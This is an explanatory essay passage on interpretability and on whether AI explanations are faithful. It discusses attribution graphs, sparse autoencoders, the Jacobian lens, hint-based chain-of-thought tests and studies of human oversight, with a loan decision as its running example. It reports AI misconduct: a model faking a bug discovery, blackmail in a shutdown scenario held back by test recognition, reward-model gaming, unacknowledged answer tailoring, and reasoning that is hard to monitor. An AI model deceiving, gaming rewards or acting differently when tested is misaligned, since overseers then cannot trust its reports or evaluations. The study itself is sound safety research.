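Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ranking pairs of features in two ways. They ranked them by how strongly one feature influenced the other according to the graph, and again by what happened in the model when they switched the first feature off. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another test, they made the same change in the model and in the imitation. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of reasoning in a graph are less reliable than single steps.

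### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They chose to publish successful cases, and say even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's neurons with a transcoder and did not correct the transcoder's errors. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so the test excluded many easy cases.

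One large gap in the graphs is that they take attention patterns as given and don't explain how they arose. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had singled out 1945, which is the interesting part of the computation.

Another gap is that nobody can interpret the error terms. The researchers asked the model for malicious software, using scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so they could not trace what had prompted the refusal.

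People also mislabel features. Researchers can check an addition feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and when Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that labels based on ordinary text had often been wrong. For example, they had thought that a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. Such mistakes must be harder to catch in a feature for harmful requests, since nobody can list all the cases.

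### Simpler tools that did better

Several studies in 2025 found that sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler tools on practical tasks. Researchers usually compare the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations fitted to labelled examples of one concept.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe on the ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team lowered the priority of this line of research.

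*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled examples. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only about 30 percent of the features were shared. The features are therefore partly a product of the method, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to read what a model has learned. This resembles the Rashomon effect, in which many different models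 fit the same records equally well, except that here several descriptions fit the same model.

Linear probes also have a limitation: someone has to name the concept first. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis about a model, but expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder. For example, nobody would have thought to build a probe for the sum of 6 and 9 in journal citations. Features don't require a concept to be named in advance, but this advantage matters much less when a requirement concerns a relationship that someone has already named. In that case, the 2025 results are a good reason to try a probe first. A probe can still mislead, because it shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

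### Reading what a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't need hand-labelled features (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each word (strictly, each token) in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

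The researchers measure how a small change in the activity at one layer alters the activity at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. Given some activity h at that layer, the lens then computes

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J translates the activity into its likely effect on the final layer, and norm rescales the result. W is the model's table for converting final-layer activity into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from effects specific to one prompt.

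For a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the predicted new answer 54 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so 70 percent of the time.

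The lens reads a small part of the model's activity, at most 10 percent of the variation at any layer, but this part has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In an experiment on 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each intermediate step into the part the lens can read and the remainder. Exchanging the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part, exchanging the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 6 percent of trials.

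These experiments used questions that require reasoning, and other tasks gave very different results. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, but it affected only the first answer.

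So the lens can show a concept that plays no part in the answer, and the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no character count appeared in the lens. Sorting tasks seem to depend little on the readable part. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word patterns at each token across a wide range of layers, the model remained about as good at judging whether a text was positive or negative. This is a serious limitation for a lender, because a model that has learned to sort applications by something like the applicant's neighbourhood might do so without leaving any trace in the lens.

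### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has applied the lens to cases from its pre-release model audits. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The words "panic" and "fake" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything suggesting deception.

A reading can be useful even when the behaviour is visible. In another case, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report it publishes with a model), an auditor fed the model fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. At the search results, the lens was full of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model left them out because it had classed them as an attempt to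 manipulate it. From the answer alone, the model could have seemed to be hiding bad news about its developer.

The lens can also help researchers check whether a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 percent of them it said that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", that figure fell to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. An auditor who relied on the original runs would have concluded that the model didn't blackmail people, but it had refrained partly because it recognized the test.

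Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Outsiders cannot inspect those models' weights, but they can try the methods on other models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

### What a requirement can ask for

A customer or regulator can reasonably ask a developer for evidence about a specific relationship. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read application letters and recommend decisions, and a regulator wants to know whether the recommendations depend on an applicant's nationality. The lender could submit pairs of letters that differ only in the stated nationality. But the model might also infer nationality from a name, a former employer or the wording, and it is hard to change all of these without changing the rest of the letter. The developer could instead find the model's internal pattern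 for nationality, suppress it, and measure how often the recommendation changes. It should also suppress random patterns of the same size, to see how often the recommendation changes anyway.

A positive result from this test would be much more informative than a negative one. If suppressing the pattern changes many more recommendations than the random changes do, the regulator has good evidence that nationality matters. If nothing changes, the model may still use nationality by a route the test missed, as happened when it kept writing in Spanish.

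No developer can yet meet a requirement to list everything a model has learned or to show that it has learned nothing harmful. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem, this would add only modest reassurance to a safety case, since the methods might easily have missed one. For example, suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a certain kind of fault, and a search finds such faults one time in four and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7 percent. If the search found 95 percent of such faults, the chance would fall to about 0.6 percent.

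Nobody knows the detection rate for methods like these, and measuring it would do more than further examples to show whether a broader requirement makes sense. Researchers could plant harmful relationships in many models and ask others, who don't know what to look for, to find them. Lindsey and colleagues did study one model with a planted goal. Its trainers had taught it to exploit some known biases in the software that scored its answers, and it also exploited others that it had not been directly trained to exploit. For example, after writing a poem it often added a verse about the poem, which the software was said to score more highly. Suppressing the relevant features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. But the researchers already knew the goal. If people in a blind trial found nearly all the planted relationships, including ones that a model uses automatically,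 it would be reasonable to ask developers to search the whole model.

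## Whether the reasons given match the computation

A lender that cannot find out everything its network has learned might ask only for the reasons behind each output. Software can easily produce these, either as a feature attribution or as a paragraph of reasoning from a language model. But the reasons may sound right and have little to do with what the model computed. Whether this matters depends on how people want to use them.

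### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. If developers train a second program to imitate explanations that people wrote, its explanations will probably be plausible, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the first model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. A judge who reads one next to a prediction of reoffending will be misled about why the model made that prediction.

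People's opinions of an explanation can't establish that it is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because the more sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

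To test faithfulness, researchers compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. One common test is to erase the words that an explanation ranks as most important and check whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rest on assumptions that may not hold. Erasure assumes that each part of the input contributes independently. Another common assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That is false in general, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path addition and the method taught in school both give 95 for 36 + 59.

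Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose, instead of asking whether the method is faithful or not. An explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find a case where the explanation doesn't match what the model does.

### Two main reasons for one refusal

Faithfulness alone doesn't determine which reason the lender should give, even when everyone can read the model. Two widely used attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, help show why.

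Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original case. The weights of that sum are the explanation. The invented loan formula is already a weighted sum, so LIME in its basic form would return the formula's own weights of −4.0, 0.3 and −1.5. These weights don't rank the reasons, because they depend on the units of the inputs. If the lender recorded debt share in percentage points, the first weight would shrink to −0.04 without changing any decision.

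SHAP uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the applicant's facts one at a time and updating the expected score after each. A fact's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over every order in which someone could reveal the facts:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

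Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The loan formula has three features, so the calculation for years in the job has four terms. As before, it treats the features as independent and uses the average for any fact not yet revealed:

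| Facts already known | Share of orders | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Debt share | 1/6 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Missed payments | 1/6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1/3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The change is −1.2 every time, so the Shapley value is −1.2, the same share that the shorter calculation for weighted sums gave.

The order matters only when features interact. Suppose a different model subtracted a point only from people who had both high debts and a short time in the job. Starting from someone who had neither, adding the first fact would change nothing, and adding the second would subtract the whole point. Averaging over the two orders assigns half a point to each fact, even though removing either one would remove the entire penalty.

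In the actual formula, the Shapley values make her short time in the job the main reason for the refusal, though Biran and McKeown's narrative roles counted it slightly in her favour. For a weighted sum, the two methods differ only in whom they compare her with, and the lender could choose other comparisons too. The table gives the result for three, with negative numbers counting towards refusal:

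| She is compared with | Starting score | Debt share | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 0.7 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| The average refused applicant | −1.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Someone with zero for every feature | 1.0 | −1.8 | +0.3 | 0 |

All three rows end at her score of −0.5 and are true of the formula, so faithfulness alone doesn't determine the main reason. A requirement to "state the main reason" is incomplete unless it specifies the comparison. If she wants to know why she was refused when most people with her income get loans, she needs a comparison with those people. Specifying the comparison in advance also prevents the lender from trying several and reporting the least embarrassing reason.

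### Checks on post-hoc methods

Nobody can check an attribution for a large network against a formula. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimal test for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers and made the maps again. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change. Some methods' maps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did. They mostly traced the edges of objects, so they could look convincing regardless of what the network had learned.

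Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that uninformative maps can easily score well on this test. They also showed that when researchers randomize only the upper layers, strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive, so even a good map should change only partly. Researchers can still use the test to detect a method that ignores the model, but not to establish that a method is faithful or to rank methods.

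Practitioners often get conflicting attributions for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that interviewees had no principled way to resolve such conflicts. Many went with the method they preferred. The loan example suggests that some conflicts are harmless, since two methods can make different comparisons and both be correct. But a practitioner who doesn't know which comparison each method makes can't tell a harmless conflict from an error.

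*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how the output responds when a feature changes. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would get her the loan should therefore ask the lender to run the model with the lower debt.

A counterfactual explanation, which tells an applicant what change would have reversed the decision, can be exactly true of the model and still be poor advice. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified only if an unbroken path of possible cases, all given the same output, connects it to a real training case that the model classified correctly. An irregular model might, for example, approve anyone whose debt share is between 31.2 and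 31.4 percent and refuse everyone on either side, although no past borrower was in that range. An applicant told to aim for 31.3 percent would be relying on an artifact of training. Laugel and colleagues found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several datasets, and most of the methods they examined didn't distinguish them from justified ones.

The invented formula passes this test whenever it has approved at least one borrower correctly. Its approvals all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a straight line between two approved cases never crosses into refusals. But "justified" here means only that the advice has some support in the data. The lender would still have to defend refusing the applicant.

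People can also make post-hoc explanations misleading on purpose, for example to hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

### Planting a hint in the question

Language models write their reasons in ordinary prose, which makes them easy to read and hard to test. Researchers usually test them by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with something added that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint:

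acknowledgment rate = switches where the text acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave the model worked examples whose correct answer was always (A), and in another, they added an answer suggested by the user. The hints reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percent on 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the hints, and only one mentioned the hint. The others gave reasons drawn from the question, many of them plausible.

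Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two that were, using six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

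Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 switches. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Newer models had higher rates than older ones in the two families that allowed a comparison, but model size was a weak predictor. Models acknowledged 79.4 percent of hints about unauthorized access to the answers, but only 53.9 percent of those attributed to a Stanford professor and 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

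These rates look much better than the earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8 percent in this study and 39 percent in the earlier one. But Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to acknowledge. The study also counts every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. Some models probably switched for other reasons, in which case they had nothing to acknowledge.

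The way researchers read the text makes a large difference as well. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways:

- A search for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, counted 74.4 percent as faithful.
- The same search followed by a panel of language models for the unclear cases counted 82.6 percent.
- A single language model, which judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7 percent.

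The acknowledgment rate for the professor hints was 97.3 percent by the panel method and 53.9 percent by the single judge. The models' text nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. A requirement that a model "acknowledge 90 percent of hints" is therefore ambiguous unless the buyer also specifies the hints and the scoring method.

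Many users see only a model's final answer, not its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models switched answers after being given a hint. In 55.4 percent of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the visible answer didn't. In 11.8 percent, neither acknowledged it. A loan applicant who received only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgments that the lender could find in its logs.

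### Cues that arrive in a file

A hint planted in the question is artificial. A language model working for a lender would get most of its information from bank statements, emails and letters that it retrieves with software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic case on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

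They asked questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should resettle Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. It came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both places. To isolate the effect of the evidence, the researchers left out cases in which the model already took a firm position without it. They then measured how often the answer followed the user's view without any statement in the chain of thought that the model was tailoring it:

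unacknowledged tailoring = share of answers that follow the view × (1 − share of those whose text records the decision)

If half of the answers followed the user's view and 40 percent of those did not record the decision, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Unacknowledged tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with messages. In a separate task, 11 of the models could usually identify the preference from the raw material, so a failure to understand it doesn't fully explain the gap.

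Instructions helped only some models. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in unacknowledged tailoring between evidence from tools and evidence in the message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because unacknowledged tailoring rose when the evidence was in the message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

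The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. With the chain of thought, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Adding the chain of thought to the context and answer raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool. This is a discouraging result for catching hidden influences by reading the reasoning. But tailoring an answer to a user's politics is different from judging an applicant, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about credit decisions.

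It is also unclear how well hint tests work on the newest closed models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post that claims only modest rigour, reports that recent Anthropic system cards called such tests ineffective because newer models no longer use the hints, and disputes that conclusion. If a model ignores a hint, the test can't show whether its reasoning would have acknowledged a hint that affected its answer. The reasoning also doesn't necessarily become more informative as models improve, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

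### Leaving a cause out

The main objection to hint tests is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a short text can't include everything that influenced a large network, so omitting the hint doesn't prove that the text misrepresents the computation.

The researchers first ran the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the same failures. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one, so in those cases the text had contributed to the answer.

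Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. With n samples that followed the hint, c of which mentioned it, the estimate for a question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model and the professor hint, the average rose to nearly 90 percent with 16 samples. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra samples hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual patterns.

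The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint only 13 percent of the time would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. An applicant gets one letter, so the single-attempt rate is the one that matters to her.

Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis is more persuasive. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. One way to separate these routes is to give the model the question without the hint, along with the chain of thought it wrote when it had the hint. They found that part of the hint's influence can pass through text that never mentions it. In that case the chain of thought is part of the computation, so it would be wrong to call it a rationalization added afterwards.

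An explanation may cite true evidence that really produced the answer and still be a bad justification, because the selection of evidence was biased. This can happen when a professor's opinion leads a model to pick out the evidence for one answer. A lender's explanation that leaves out a favourable comparison group has the same problem. Someone who suspects discrimination doesn't much care whether a letter that omits her nationality is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

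### When unfaithful reasons spoil a justification

It doesn't matter whether the reasons match the computation if people can check them and they are enough to establish the conclusion. A Lean proof is sound no matter how the model found it. When Claude says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it misdescribes its own computation but correctly shows that the answer is 95.

Some reasons, at the other extreme, justify a decision only if the model did what it reports. Suppose a language model reports that it compared an applicant's letter with 40 bank statements and found no undeclared loan. If the model read three statements and guessed, its report gives the lender no justification, even if the guess is correct. A developer who reads a chain of thought to find out whether a model is misbehaving also needs it to match what the model did.

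A lender can defend a refusal, regardless of what its network computed, if it chose its comparison groups in advance and refuses every applicant whose group has more than 10 defaults in 100. But refusal letters often give reasons that count against an applicant without being enough to justify the refusal, and in those cases the letter may omit the deciding factor.

The version of the loan formula with a postcode penalty refused an applicant in a listed postcode who spent 30 percent of her income on debt payments, had one year in her job and had missed no payments. Suppose the lender tells her that the main reason was her short time in the job. If a tenth of all applicants live in the listed postcodes, the Shapley values support this, with −1.2 for her time in the job and −0.72 for her postcode. This reason is true and agrees with a faithful attribution, but it doesn't justify the refusal,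 because an otherwise identical applicant outside the listed postcodes, with the same short time in the job, got the loan.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that could settle many such cases. Researchers change the factors that the reasoning presented as decisive and check whether the output changes as the reasoning implies. The postcode example shows that a lender also needs to test factors the explanation leaves out. Five years in her job would raise the applicant's score from −0.7 to 0.5 and get her the loan, so the letter passes the test. The fault appears only when someone changes her postcode, which the letter didn't mention. Moving her to another postcode raises her score to 0.1, and she gets the loan with the same one year in her job.

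A lender could run both tests on a sample of decisions and report how often the reasons passed each, which would give the graded measure that Jacovi and Goldberg ask for. The second test is harder because nobody can try every unmentioned factor, so someone has to decide which ones would make a refusal unacceptable.

For some decisions, the lender could avoid the problem by computing them directly from the stated reasons. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. Similarly, a language model could extract the applicant's debts, years in her job and missed payments from her documents, and the lender could then decide by applying the readable formula to those figures. An officer could check the figures against the documents. This won't work for a judgment that nobody can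 reduce to a formula, such as whether a letter convincingly explains a missed payment.

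## Whether reasons help people catch wrong outputs

A lender wants a loan officer who can overrule its software to do so when the software is wrong, and only then. A justification might help by giving her evidence to weigh, and a readable model might help by showing her where the calculation went wrong. Researchers have tested both ideas on thousands of people. In most experiments, the reasons made people more willing to accept an output but not much better at spotting a bad one.

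### Two rates to measure

Suppose an officer checks 100 incomes that the payslip program has read, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 64 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, so she decides correctly in 74 cases. With an explanation next to each figure, she accepts 76 of the right ones and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, so she decides correctly in 80 cases. Her overall score is higher, but it is the same as if she had accepted every figure without looking, and she catches six fewer errors than she did without explanations.

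An experiment therefore has to report how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, and compare the result with how the software performs alone. Satisfaction, trust and the overall rate of agreement can't replace these figures, since all three can rise while people miss more errors.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. They compared three kinds of explanation: a trace of the steps the system took, a justification giving the reasons behind them, and an account of its overall strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most, which fits Swartout's finding that a trace leaves out what people want to know. But Ye and Johnson measured acceptance rather than correctness, so a justification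 would have scored just as well if it had led auditors to accept a wrong conclusion.

### Buying or avoiding a stock

Biran and McKeown used a better measure to test their justifications, which are short texts that present some of a model's features as normal evidence and others as missing or contrary evidence. Participants saw a classifier's prediction about a stock and decided whether to buy the stock or avoid it. The approach significantly helped participants judge correctly whether a prediction was accurate. It also significantly increased their satisfaction with the justification, which was measured separately.

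This is real evidence in favour of justifications, but the task was unusual. Nobody can tell from a summary of the evidence which stock predictions will fail, because much of what moves a price hasn't happened yet. Anyone who followed every prediction would have been right as often as the classifier, so people given justifications have to beat the classifier's own accuracy.

It apparently didn't. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, review experiments of this kind and place this one among those in which explanations improved people's decisions, but not beyond what the model could do alone. They add that in these studies the model was much better than the people it advised. Participants could therefore have made better decisions just by trusting it more, as the officer did with the payslips.

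### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of readable models, with four experiments and 3,800 participants recruited online. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that was a weighted sum, like the loan formula. Some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

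In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced twelve apartments. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it in a useful sense. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. On average, people would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its figures.

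The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, even though seeing the weight on bathrooms should have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average gave the same result.

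The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly, and both made larger corrections.

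A lender could copy either remedy by asking officers for their own view before showing them the score, or by flagging unusual applications. Flagging requires someone to know what counts as unusual, and the readable model helped with this. The researchers say that they designed their traps by looking at the weights, and that finding such cases in a black box would have been harder. The weights revealed a fault to people studying the model, even though they distracted people pricing one apartment. Researchers also found the asthma rule by studying a model rather than individual patients.

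The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars to price apartments with one kind of model. A credit analyst who works with the same formula every day might not find three weights distracting.

### Explanations against a confidence score

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of them the software was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, the software raised people's accuracy from 51.1 to 74.6 percent, but it was right 87.0 percent of the time on its own, so removing the people would have raised accuracy further.

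Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and a program together do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which the software was about as accurate as the participants. Two tasks were to judge whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and the third was to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. One group saw the software's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer. The researchers adapted these arguments from a preparation book, or made them up when the recommended answer was wrong.

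On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the software 84 percent. People who saw the software's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 percent of the time. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted answer gave 88 percent, which was not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, people and software together were also more accurate than either alone, and explanations again brought no detectable improvement over showing the confidence score.

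The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers tried to correct this by also explaining the runner-up answer whenever the software's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because someone who distrusts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

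The book reviews were an exception. When the software was wrong about one, people who saw the explanation did about 5 percent better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the software's mistakes here were on reviews that people found easy. When a review is clearly negative, highlighting a compliment in it won't persuade people that it is positive.

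### Reasons that people can check

Fok and Weld build a theory on this kind of difference. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify that the answer is correct. In their main example, a program reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws the route, she can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the good routes and works only on the mazes where the drawn route fails. She and the program together can then outperform either one alone, even if the program is less accurate than she is.

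Checking the drawn route can confirm that a route exists, but it can't rule one out. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but another route may still exist. If the program reports that there is no route, it has no line to draw, so people can't check that answer this way.

A list of the features that mattered most to a model doesn't permit this kind of check. A loan officer who learns that short job tenure took 1.2 points off an applicant's score knows something about the model, but can't tell from that whether the applicant would have defaulted. She may feel confirmed if the list matches her hunch, and explain away the difference if it doesn't. Fok and Weld consider the faithfulness of an explanation largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind, although they accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model.

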